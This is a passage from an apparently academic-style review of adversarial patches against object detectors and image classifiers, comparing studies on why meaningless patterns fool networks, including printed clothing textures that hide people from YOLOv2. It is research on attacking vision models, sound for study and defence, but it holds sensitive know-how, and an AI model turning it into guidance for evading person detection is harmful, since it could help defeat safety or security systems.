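In an appearing attack, the attacker may need only an ordinary picture of the target object, because detectors learn from photographs and such a picture contains the features they learned to find. For example, one of the detectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested detected a pasted keyboard with high confidence.

An ordinary picture is not a reliable way to cause a false detection. The elephant went undetected in many positions, and in one the detector labelled it a chair. Optimisation could still help an attacker by making the false detection more consistent, although much of the effect comes from recognisable content. Such content has no comparable role in a hiding attack.

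*Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports an even stronger effect from an ordinary picture, though on a model that controls a robot, not on an object detector. A picture of a robot gripper reduced the robot's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in another. UADA, an attack with an optimised patch, reduced it to 46.8% and 26.0%. This may be because the model uses the sight of the robot's own gripper to decide how to move, so a second gripper misleads it directly. An ordinary picture can therefore beat an optimised patch, but probably only if it shows something the model relies on.

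### Meaningless patches that do no more than grey

An optimised patch can lose its advantage over a plain grey square when the detector changes. In their follow-up, Bayer and colleagues trained the same YOLOv7 architecture from scratch on a different dataset of people. On this new detector, mAP was 0.84 with the 375 patches, which had been optimised against the original weights, and 0.85 with grey squares. On another version, trained on a small set of pedestrian photographs, grey squares did more damage than the patches, with an mAP of 0.61 compared with 0.71 for the patches.

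They also trained detectors on photographs in which a quarter of the people carried patches. One of these detectors had an mAP of 0.84 on people without patches and 0.95 on people with them. The patterns were the same as before and no more recognisable, but they now helped the detector, apparently because it had learned to use the patch as a sign that a person was there. Grey squares still lowered its score to 0.72.

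Retraining doesn't always have this effect. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch still left a retrained YOLOv2 with an AP of 7.5. But older patches failed in Liang and colleagues' data, which included photographs of people in shirts printed with patches made against earlier detectors. With no new patch added, every model they tested found at least 95% of these people, so they treated the shirts as ordinary clothing. To be adversarial, a pattern has to suit the detector it is meant to fool, whether or not it has recognisable content.

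## What inside the detector responds to the pattern?

Researchers have several explanations for how a pattern meaningless to people can change a detector's output. They concern what the pattern contains, how strongly the network responds to it, how far that response spreads across the image, and what happens in attention-based detectors. Much of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers, and not all of it applies to detectors.

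### Predictive features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples work because classifiers rely on patterns that really predict the class but that people cannot see. Training optimises a classifier only for accuracy, so it doesn't favour a tail or ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

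Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

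A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second, so an attacker can turn it against the correct label.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make, so some features may withstand a patch but not a faint perturbation, or the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues used faint perturbations in their experiments.

In their main experiment, they took a training image, say of a dog, perturbed it until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations had been just quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

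| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. The fixed rule is the stricter test because if every dog in training is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible dog will label real dogs "cat" and score badly. Much of what the new classifier learned must have come from the perturbations.

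The fixed rule also addresses an objection from Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). A perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of ordinary, visible cat features, and with random labels a classifier could learn a little from it. With the fixed rule, visible features mostly point to the wrong answer, so a small leak would not explain the result.

On this view, a "meaningless" patch has content for the network. A hiding patch might contain patterns that usually appeared with something other than a person in the training photographs. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that the architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made on the original network. The same explanation would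 fit the strong transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN that Wu and colleagues measured with their patch.

### Bugs, and fragments of real objects

Not every adversarial example has such content. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fooled one classifier while ten others of the same design still gave the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the classifier trained on the relabelled images scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% when the standard attack was used.

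Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule can still separate the images when each pixel changes by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The trained network failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. He attributes this to overfitting the noisy labels, since the images contain no fragile features.

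Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and uses "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

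For patches, the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch still worked on a retrained YOLOv2, which suggests it exploits something more general than one set of weights. Bayer and colleagues' 375 patches were no more effective than grey squares against a YOLOv7 trained from scratch on other data. Those patches seem to exploit a bug particular to the original detector, but a detector trained on different photographs might also have learned different features.

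*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features are less useful than ordinary image features, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone. This matters less to an attacker, who only needs the detector to rely on them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that holds for detectors, a patch could be full of meaningful fragments and still show no object that a person could name. However, the hypothesis concerns classifiers, and we can't tell whether a blotchy patch contains such fragments from its appearance alone.

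### Unusually large activations

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers (a vector) at every location. The vector's norm, or magnitude, roughly measures how strongly the network responds there. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that patches that fool classifiers produce much larger norms at their own location than the rest of the image does.

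In the classifiers they studied, this follows from arithmetic. The network averages the vectors from all locations before it chooses a class, so a patch that affects only a few locations has to change them a lot. Yu and colleagues assume that the change can point away from the right class and towards the wrong one equally, which makes it count √2 times. Suppose the final map has n locations and the patch changes k of them by the same amount. The change then has to exceed the average normal norm by a factor of

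n / (√2 · k)

If the patch affects 16 locations in a 7 by 7 map, the factor is 49 / (1.414 × 16), or about 2.2. If it affects only 8, the factor is about 4.3.

Yu and colleagues calculated the minimum more carefully, from the measured spread of a pixel's influence in the classifier ResNet-50, and also arrived at 2.2. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the actual ratio exceeded this in 99.2% of the images they tested. The average ratio rose through the network, measuring 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at four successive depths. The patch therefore doesn't have to produce an extreme response in the early layers, because the later ones amplify its effect.

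To limit the effect, they inserted layers that shorten any vector whose norm exceeds a set multiple of the map's average. This made classifiers more robust, even to attackers who knew about the layers, while accuracy on unpatched images stayed satisfactory. The improvement suggests that the patches need large norms to work, which makes it better evidence than the presence of large norms alone.

The arithmetic does not apply directly to detectors. YOLOv2 computes each candidate's scores from the vector at that candidate's own grid cell, rather than from an average over the whole image. A patch on someone's chest lies on or near the cells used to score that person, so it doesn't have to outweigh the rest of the picture. It could hide the person by changing the direction of a few vectors without making them unusually long.

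Still, detectors also show signs of over-activation. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues used it as the basis for a defence called Z-Mask in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (2023). Z-Mask measures how many standard deviations the internal activations lie from their usual values, and masks the pixels corresponding to suspicious regions. In their tests on object detection and segmentation, it outperformed earlier defences against pasted and printed patches.

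Zheng and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about Z-Mask gains little by keeping a patch's activations normal, because suppressing them also weakens the attack. This supports the idea that over-activation contributes to the patch's effect. But almost any extra training requirement can weaken a patch, and Zheng and colleagues do not compare this one with another of similar severity. The amount of over-activation may also vary from patch to patch. Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *Saliuitl*, list heavy reliance on fixed saliency thresholds as a shortcoming of existing methods for recovering from patch attacks.

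### How far a patch can reach

A patch can hide an object it does not touch. DPatch had already lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP when placed in a corner of the image, but false detections at the patch can also lower mAP. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) excluded such false detections from the score and tested only images in which no object of the target class overlapped with the patch.

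Their patch was a square of 100 by 100 pixels near the top left corner of a 416-by-416 image, less than 6% of its area. They trained one patch per class to lower YOLOv2's probability for that class, and tested each on new images. Mean AP over 20 classes fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, mean AP fell from 76.04 to 55.42. A white square, random noise or an ordinary object pasted in the same corner left it between 75.9 and 76.4, so covering part of the object cannot explain the drop.

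The patch can have this effect because each grid cell's output depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. A layer with filters k pixels wide widens the field by (k − 1) · j, where j is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Each pooling layer in YOLOv2 halves the map's width and height and so doubles j. It also widens the field slightly, since it combines two positions in each direction. Layers with 1-by-1 filters add nothing. The calculation for the whole of YOLOv2 is:

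| Distance j | Number of 3-by-3 layers | Field after them | Field after the next pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 62 | 70 |
| 16 | 3 | 166 | 182 |
| 32 | 6 | 566 | – |

The final receptive field is 566 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, and extends 283 pixels in each direction from the centre of the cell. Saha and colleagues' patch ends 105 pixels from the left and top edges of the image, so it can affect any cell whose centre is within 388 pixels of both edges, which is 144 of the 169 cells.

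To test whether this reach was the cause, they replaced the filters in all the later layers with 1-by-1 filters. By the same calculation, this shrinks the receptive field to 182 pixels, so the patch can affect only 36 cells. The attack stopped working, with a mean AP of 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. The modified detector was much less accurate even without the patch, so the change is not a practical defence, but the result is unusually direct evidence about the mechanism.

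The calculation gives only the outer limit of a patch's influence. Yu and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that a pixel's typical influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers. This may be why noise in a corner does not affect YOLOv2, and why an optimised patch there has to use connections that normally have little influence.

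A detector has a reason to use distant pixels, because an object's surroundings help to predict what it is. Saha and colleagues trained another YOLOv2 with a penalty for using anything outside an object's box. Its mean AP without a patch was almost unchanged at 76.09, and a patch trained against it reduced this to 64.84, a drop about half as large as the original model's. Context therefore seems to account for a good part of the attack's effect. But the importance of context varies widely by class. The patch cut AP from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes, but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. It isn't obvious why, since dining tables also tend to appear in typical surroundings.

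The size of a network's receptive fields affects how concentrated a patch's over-activation must be. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence for classifiers that uses small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a few local features. The attacker must then create a small region of abnormally high values, which the defence searches for and masks. With larger receptive fields, an attacker can spread the same influence over more locations.

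### Drawing attention in a transformer

Transformer detectors such as DETR have another way to carry information across an image. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a map, and each location becomes a token, a vector that the transformer processes together with all the others. From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and then replaces each token with a weighted average of the values:

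Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. The softmax turns the similarity scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose there are 625 tokens and a query is equally similar to all their keys. Each token then has a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises the score of one key by s, that token's weight becomes

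eˢ / (eˢ + 624)

This is about 50% of the weight when s is 6.4 and 99% when s is 11, which leaves 1% for the rest of the picture.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that a patch can draw the attention of nearly all queries to a single key. In the networks it examined, the queries tend to lie close together, and the keys form a cluster some distance away. Moving one key towards the queries can therefore make it the best match for most of them.

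Ordinary attacks tend not to exploit this weakness. When the softmax is close to its limits, small changes in similarity hardly change the attention weights, so little gradient flows through them to guide the optimisation. In DETR's inner encoder layers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues instead trained patches directly on the similarity scores before the softmax, so that queries would match the patch's key.

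They tested this on 100 photographs with a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image. They ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch. The table gives mAP for two versions of DETR, which differ in the convolutional network that processes the image first.

| Patch trained to | DETR with ResNet-50 | DETR with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.41 |
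| Make DETR report background | 34.91 | 31.76 |
| Draw attention only | 29.52 | 2.05 |
| Do both | 21.03 | 2.07 |

The attention-only patch is the most informative because its training did not use the detector's output. It removed nearly all detections on the ResNet-101 version of the detector. The effect was much weaker on ResNet-50, where a smaller attention-only patch of 48 by 48 pixels did no better than the ordinary attack. Attention capture is therefore a serious weakness in some models, but not equally in all detectors that use attention. The tests were digital and kept the patch in a fixed position, which is much easier than using a printed patch on a moving person.

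### Deformable DETR and YOLOv7 in the same benchmark

Attention capture might explain why Deformable DETR did so much worse than YOLOv7 in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. The scores without patches, given in their supplement, rule out the simplest alternative, that Deformable DETR was poor at detecting people even without patches. The table compares AP for people with and without hiding patches, with no defence in use.

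| Detector | AP without patches | Mean AP with hiding patches | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 92.23 | 4.56 | 5% |
| CenterNet | 92.10 | 14.66 | 16% |
| SSD | 81.28 | 16.59 | 20% |
| YOLOv2 | 82.19 | 21.73 | 26% |
| RetinaNet | 96.03 | 25.84 | 27% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 28.40 | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20 | 28.89 | 30% |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36 | 39.97 | 42% |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 46.03 | 49% |
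| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 46.37 | 48% |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 65.14 | 68% |

Attention capture is nonetheless a doubtful explanation. When Deformable DETR processes the image, each query uses only a few sampled points, and the network computes their weights from the query itself rather than by comparing queries with keys, as DETR does. Lovisotto and colleagues expect other kinds of attention to be less affected by the weakness they found. The benchmark's patches also came from attacks on the detector's scores, an approach that tended to miss the weakness in DETR. It is also unclear which model was tested, because Zheng and colleagues call it "DDETR" but cite the original DETR paper.

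Differences between the attacks could also distort the comparison. Zheng and colleagues used the same eight hiding methods on Deformable DETR and YOLOv7, which limits this problem, and added others only for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. But they trained a new patch for each combination of detector and method, so the patches differed. If a method's settings suit one detector better than another, a high AP may reflect a poorly trained patch rather than a robust detector. The eight methods are also not independent, because three are variants of one attack, T-SEA.

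The rest of the table gives little support for a simple ranking of architectures. CenterNet and SSD are convolutional and came closest to Deformable DETR. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with a branch that outlines objects, yet their scores differ by more than 17 points. Each newer YOLO version in the table did better than the one before, but the versions differ in training as well as design. In the newer tests by Liang and colleagues, patches succeeded about equally often against YOLO26s and the transformer RT-DETRv2.

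### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. A single patch could contain features that the detector associates with background, produce activations that grow large as later layers amplify them, and affect distant cells through wide receptive fields or attention. The explanations based on shared features and on bugs come closer to conflicting, although one patch could exploit some of each.

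Nakkiran's method suggests a way to separate them. An attacker could train a patch to hide people from one detector while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still detect them. If that patch works as well on its target as an ordinary one, a strong attack does not need shared features. If it is much weaker, ordinary patches probably depend on shared features.

Restricting the receptive field should also be tested with patches worn on the body. Saha and colleagues tested it only with patches in a corner, which have to affect detections far away. A patch on the chest should keep much of its effect on a detector with small receptive fields, because it would still fall within the fields of the cells over the person's body. If it lost its effect too, long-range context would matter more to ordinary hiding attacks than the patch's position on the body suggests.

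To test whether over-activation itself helps a patch fool the detector, researchers can compare patches trained with a limit on the detector's internal activation norms to patches trained with an unrelated restriction of similar severity. The result would support a role for large activations only if the norm limit weakened the patches more than the other restriction did.

A researcher could run a transformer detector on a patched image using the attention weights from the same image without the patch. If the detector then found the missing objects, the change in attention would be responsible. Lovisotto and colleagues came close to this when they traced the effect on DETR to the single token they had targeted, but their result doesn't isolate attention, because a token can also do damage through its value.

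## Is it texture or colour that does the work?

In *CAPGen*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the colours of patches while keeping their shapes, and also rearranged the same colours into new shapes. They wanted to recolour existing patches to match a snowfield or a shrubbery, which is only worthwhile if the patches still fool the detector in their new colours.

### Splitting a patch into colours and a map

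CAPGen builds a patch from a few base colours, three by default. To match a setting, the program sorts the pixels of photographs taken there into three groups of similar colour and uses the centre of each group. A separate map holds three probabilities for each pixel of the patch, one per base colour. Training changes the map and leaves the colours fixed. The colour t of a pixel is

t = Σₖ cₖ · rₖ, where rₖ = mₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ mⱼ^(1/τ)

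Here cₖ is a base colour, mₖ is its probability at that pixel, and τ is a constant. Setting τ to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, which exaggerates the differences. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%, so most pixels end up with almost exactly one of the three colours.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues picked two sets of three colours at random and compared five kinds of patch on the INRIA pedestrian photographs:

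- plain grey
- the fixed colours in a random arrangement
- the fixed colours in an arrangement optimised from scratch
- an ordinary AdvPatch, trained with a free choice of colours and then repainted in the fixed ones
- the same AdvPatch in its original colours

They trained and tested each optimised patch on the same detector, and repeated the experiment with vehicles and with two more detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet. The table gives mean mAP, with separate figures where there are two colour sets.

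| Patch | People, six detectors | Vehicles, six detectors | People, FCOS and RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.47 | 56.15 | 74.90 |
| Grey | 81.84 | 47.73 | 68.78 |
| Fixed colours, random arrangement | 82.38, 82.18 | 47.46, 47.29 | 70.32, 69.48 |
| Fixed colours, optimised from scratch | 48.04, 48.15 | 30.90, 31.74 | 9.78, 11.29 |
| AdvPatch in the fixed colours | 22.92, 26.08 | 21.88, 22.44 | 6.22, 6.25 |
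| AdvPatch in its own colours | 19.58 | 20.34 | 2.82 |

Repainting barely weakened the patches. On the six detectors, the AdvPatch lowered mAP for people by 62 points more than a grey patch did, and the two repainted versions kept 95% and 90% of that extra drop. When Li and colleagues started from T-SEA, an attack that transfers better, repainting changed white-box mAP by less than one point on each of three detectors.

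### What the comparison isolates

Li and colleagues treat the repainted AdvPatch as a test of pattern and the patch optimised from scratch as a test of colour. Since 22.92 is much lower than 48.04, they conclude that detectors are more vulnerable to patterns than to colours. That may well be right, but this comparison doesn't support it. Both patches have optimised patterns and use the same three colours, so the 25-point gap shows only that one arrangement of those colours is better than the other.

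A cleaner test compares optimised and random arrangements of the same three colours. With the first colour set arranged at random, mean mAP was 82.38, no better for the attacker than grey, so the colours by themselves had no measurable effect. Optimising the arrangement from scratch lowered mean mAP to 48.04, and using the AdvPatch's arrangement lowered it to 22.92.

Optimisation from scratch did much worse than repainting, which is odd because it could have found the repainted pattern. One possible reason is that the tenth power in the formula makes small changes to a pixel's probabilities hardly affect the result once one colour has nearly all the weight. At a weight of 99.4%, the gradient is about a fortieth of what it is at 50%, so a colour that dominates early may be hard to replace. The fixed colours were probably not the main obstacle, since optimisation from scratch came within about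 five points of repainting on FCOS and RetinaNet.

Colour does have some effect. With the second colour set, the repainted patch left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 51.10, compared with 33.73 for the original, so repainting removed nearly a third of the patch's advantage over grey on this detector. Li and colleagues also found that patches tended to get stronger as the number of base colours rose from 3 to 93. But more colours also allow finer gradations between neighbouring pixels, so this result concerns the pattern as well.

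The two colour sets are also similar in brightness. The usual formula for perceived brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives about 73, 120 and 62 for the colours in the first set and about 87, 109 and 59 for those in the second. In both sets the second colour, a green, is the brightest and the third is the darkest. If the program replaced colours in the listed order, both repainted patches were light and dark in the same places. Li and colleagues define a pattern by the relative size of pixel values, so a colour set that swapped light and dark would change the pattern too. The experiment doesn't show whether a patch would still fool the detector after that change.

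### When repainting fails

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result for repainting. Its patterns look like military splinter camouflage. The program scatters 256 points, gives each a colour from a fixed palette, and paints every pixel in the colour of the nearest point. Training can move the points but not change the colours.

A random Voronoi pattern is a better control than the random arrangement in CAPGen. Choosing a colour independently for each pixel produces something like static, which differs from an optimised patch in coarseness as well as layout. A random Voronoi pattern has the same palette and number of coloured cells as an optimised Voronoi pattern, so the two differ mainly in the layout of the cells.

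The layout mattered a great deal when the pattern covered the clothes of computer-rendered people. With a palette called Night 1, YOLOv10's AP was 0.70 for the random pattern and 0.26 for the optimised one. With four other palettes, it was 0.59–0.65 for the random patterns and 0.26–0.29 for the optimised ones. (This AP averages over stricter overlap requirements than AP@0.5, so its values are lower.) But when the researchers pasted the patterns onto people as ordinary patches, AP fell only from 0.45 to 0.39–0.42. This may be because clothes cover more of the body, but the test of the pasted patches was also harder, since it used a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

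Repainting the optimised patterns with other palettes "largely nullifies the effect", and they tolerated only limited changes to single colours. This is hard to reconcile with CAPGen unless the kind of repainting matters. A new camouflage palette may change which cells are lighter than their neighbours, or make two adjacent colours so similar that the edge between them almost disappears. Until someone tests this directly, CAPGen is better evidence that a patch can still work after some colour changes than that its colours are irrelevant.

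### Shifting colours and blurring detail

Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, separated colour from local detail in another way, using patches that made an image classifier, ResNet-50, give a chosen wrong label. The patches were 70 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide. Shao trained some of them with a penalty on brightness, which made them dark and less conspicuous. He then either added the same amount to every colour value or applied a slight blur that mixes each pixel with its immediate neighbours. The table gives the attack success rate on 1,000 images.

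| Patch | Unchanged | Colours shifted | 3-by-3 blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89.4% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| Darker | 89.5% | 87.9% | 22.7% |
| Darkest | 74.2% | 75.3% | 10.1% |

Shao concludes that local texture is the key feature and that a patch doesn't need particular colours. The blur result is striking, but the colour test is weaker than it looks, because adding one number to all three colour channels mostly changes brightness and leaves every difference between pixels intact. Shao also kept the shift small enough that no value went out of range, so if the unrestricted patch had values close to both black and white, it could hardly be shifted at all. The darkest patch had more room, so its result is more informative.

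The blur figures may not apply to detectors either. Shao's training objective had no smoothness term, so training did not discourage patterns that depend on differences between adjacent pixels. A patch trained with a total variation penalty should lose less of its effect when blurred.

Colour can still affect how quickly an attacker finds a patch. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), patches optimised against a detector took on the target object's colours. Training converged fastest when the patch started with those colours and slowest when it started grey. These results don't show that the finished patch needs the object's colours.

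### A texture that works from any crop

In this research, a texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or gravel, so any sufficiently large piece is as good as any other. People often use the word more broadly, for whatever is left after removing colour. The patch from Thys and colleagues is not a texture in the narrower sense, since it works much better whole than in pieces.

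When adversarial patches are put on clothes, a camera beside or behind the wearer captures only part of a patch, or parts of several. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with AdvTexture, a repeating pattern trained so that any crop of it hides the wearer from the detector.

The researchers first train a network that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. The network applies the same operations at every position, so a larger grid gives a larger cloth with similar patterns throughout. They then freeze the network and optimise one small grid to use as a repeating tile. While optimising it, they crop the tile as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom, so crops that straddle a seam must also fool the detector.

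In tests on YOLOv2, AP started at 1 because the detector's own boxes were used as the correct answers. A repeating texture of random colours lowered it only to 0.963. The whole patch from Thys and colleagues lowered it to 0.352, but random crops from a sheet tiled with that patch lowered it only to 0.827. Random crops of AdvTexture lowered it to 0.362, almost as low as the whole patch. Optimising the pixels of a repeating tile directly, without the network, lowered it only to 0.664.

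Three people then wore clothes made from the printed cloth and turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away. YOLOv2 missed them in 74.3% of frames, averaged over nine confidence thresholds, compared with 8.7% for the random texture. The rate was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt, which fits the idea that the visible area of cloth matters.

AdvTexture shows that a hiding attack doesn't need one fixed layout lined up with the body, but not that overall statistics are enough. The network's input for each crop was a 9 by 9 grid, while the repeating tile was only 4 by 4, so each crop probably contained at least one complete tile with its internal arrangement intact. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) likewise describes the optimisation as still based on adversarial patches, despite the name. The poor performance of Wu and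 colleagues' upside-down poster also suggests that arrangement matters.

### Patches from a dictionary of textures

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, came closer to testing texture alone, though on classifiers rather than object detectors. They built a dictionary of 30 texture images for each of 1,000 classes. For each training photograph, they recorded which features of a network called VGG19 tend to occur together, regardless of where in the image they occur. They then grouped similar records and generated an image from noise to match each group.

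To attack a different classifier, a program selects a texture from the target class, a piece of it to crop and a place to paste it, using only the classifier's output scores. It never adjusts individual pixels, so the attack depends on textures that already resemble the target class.

Single-colour patches made the classifiers mislabel nearly every image. Letting the program choose the colour, instead of using grey, modestly reduced the area the patches had to cover, from 6.67% of the image to 5.37% on average. But when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, single-colour patches succeeded only about 26% of the time. Textured patches succeeded 97% to 100% of the time and covered less of the image. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues explain that a single-colour patch can remove information but can't add any.

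This result is more relevant to appearing attacks than to hiding attacks, which don't need to produce a particular wrong label. It does show that a texture with no recognisable object can be strong evidence for a class, at least in a classifier.

### Are networks biased towards texture?

PatchAttack builds on the well-known claim that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's did so only 22.1% of the time. After the researchers trained the same architecture on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes texture useless as a clue, that figure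 rose to 81%.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues attacked a "Shape-Network", trained to rely on shape rather than texture, and found it essentially no less vulnerable to texture patches. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% or less, and targeted attacks succeeded at least 96.3% of the time. This suggests that texture bias doesn't explain why the patches work, since a network with less of that bias should have resisted them.

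This result is weaker evidence against the texture explanation than it first appears. The Shape-Network's accuracy on unpatched images was 73.7%. Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape preference of 81% in a network that reached only 60.18% on ordinary images, while versions that also trained on ordinary photographs reached 74.59% and 76.72%. The attacked network was therefore probably one of the versions that also trained on photographs, and it may have gone back to using texture.

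The original claim has also been challenged, because the texture in the conflict images fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) faded the background to white and found that ResNet-50's preference for texture changed in proportion to the amount of background texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that all its models relied more on shape when the background texture was less prominent.

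Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than using images with conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts of the object.

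| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (3-by-3 shuffle) | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape (6-by-6 shuffle) | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture (smoothing that keeps edges) | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But the test weakened the cues by different amounts. By their own measures, taken at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

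Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. They argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture. They also find that the texture cue in the conflict images contains shape information, and that one cue is often much stronger than the other. The usual score also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

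### What survives for detectors

The patch experiments fit the view that convolutional classifiers depend heavily on local structure, whether one calls it texture or local shape, and much less on colour. This is more cautious than the claim that networks see texture and people see shape, which is too simple to explain why patches work. A blotchy patch shows no object, but it has plenty of local structure, including edges and corners. Dependence on local structure would also explain why repainting a patch often doesn't weaken it, as long as the contrasts between neighbouring areas remain.

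These studies of bias tested classifiers, and a detector may use the same cues differently because it also has to find an object's edges to draw a box. Geirhos and colleagues also used their networks as the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Pre-training on repainted images alone gave an mAP of 70.6 on Pascal VOC, almost the same as the 70.7 from ordinary pre-training, although that network was much worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Pre-training on both kinds of images and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised mAP to 75.1. Detection therefore seems to need less texture in pre-training than classification does, but these detectors could have learned to use texture again when they trained on Pascal VOC. Geirhos and colleagues did not test the detectors against patches. Training a new hiding patch against each detector would show whether relying less on texture makes it harder to fool.

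## Do patches depend on high-frequency detail?

Local structure in a patch can range from a blotch that fills half of it to the difference between neighbouring pixels. For patches on object detectors, the evidence mostly suggests that coarser structure causes the errors, but much of it is indirect. Several defences assume instead that the finest detail is responsible.

### Images as sums of waves

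Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves. For one row of N pixels, the brightness at position x is

p(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ cos(2πkx/N + φₖ), with k from 1 to N/2

The frequency k is the number of cycles that fit across the row. The amplitude aₖ is the wave's strength, and the phase φₖ determines where its light and dark parts fall. A whole image is built the same way, using waves in every direction. Low frequencies make up broad blobs and gradual shading, and high frequencies make up texture, noise and the sharpness of edges.

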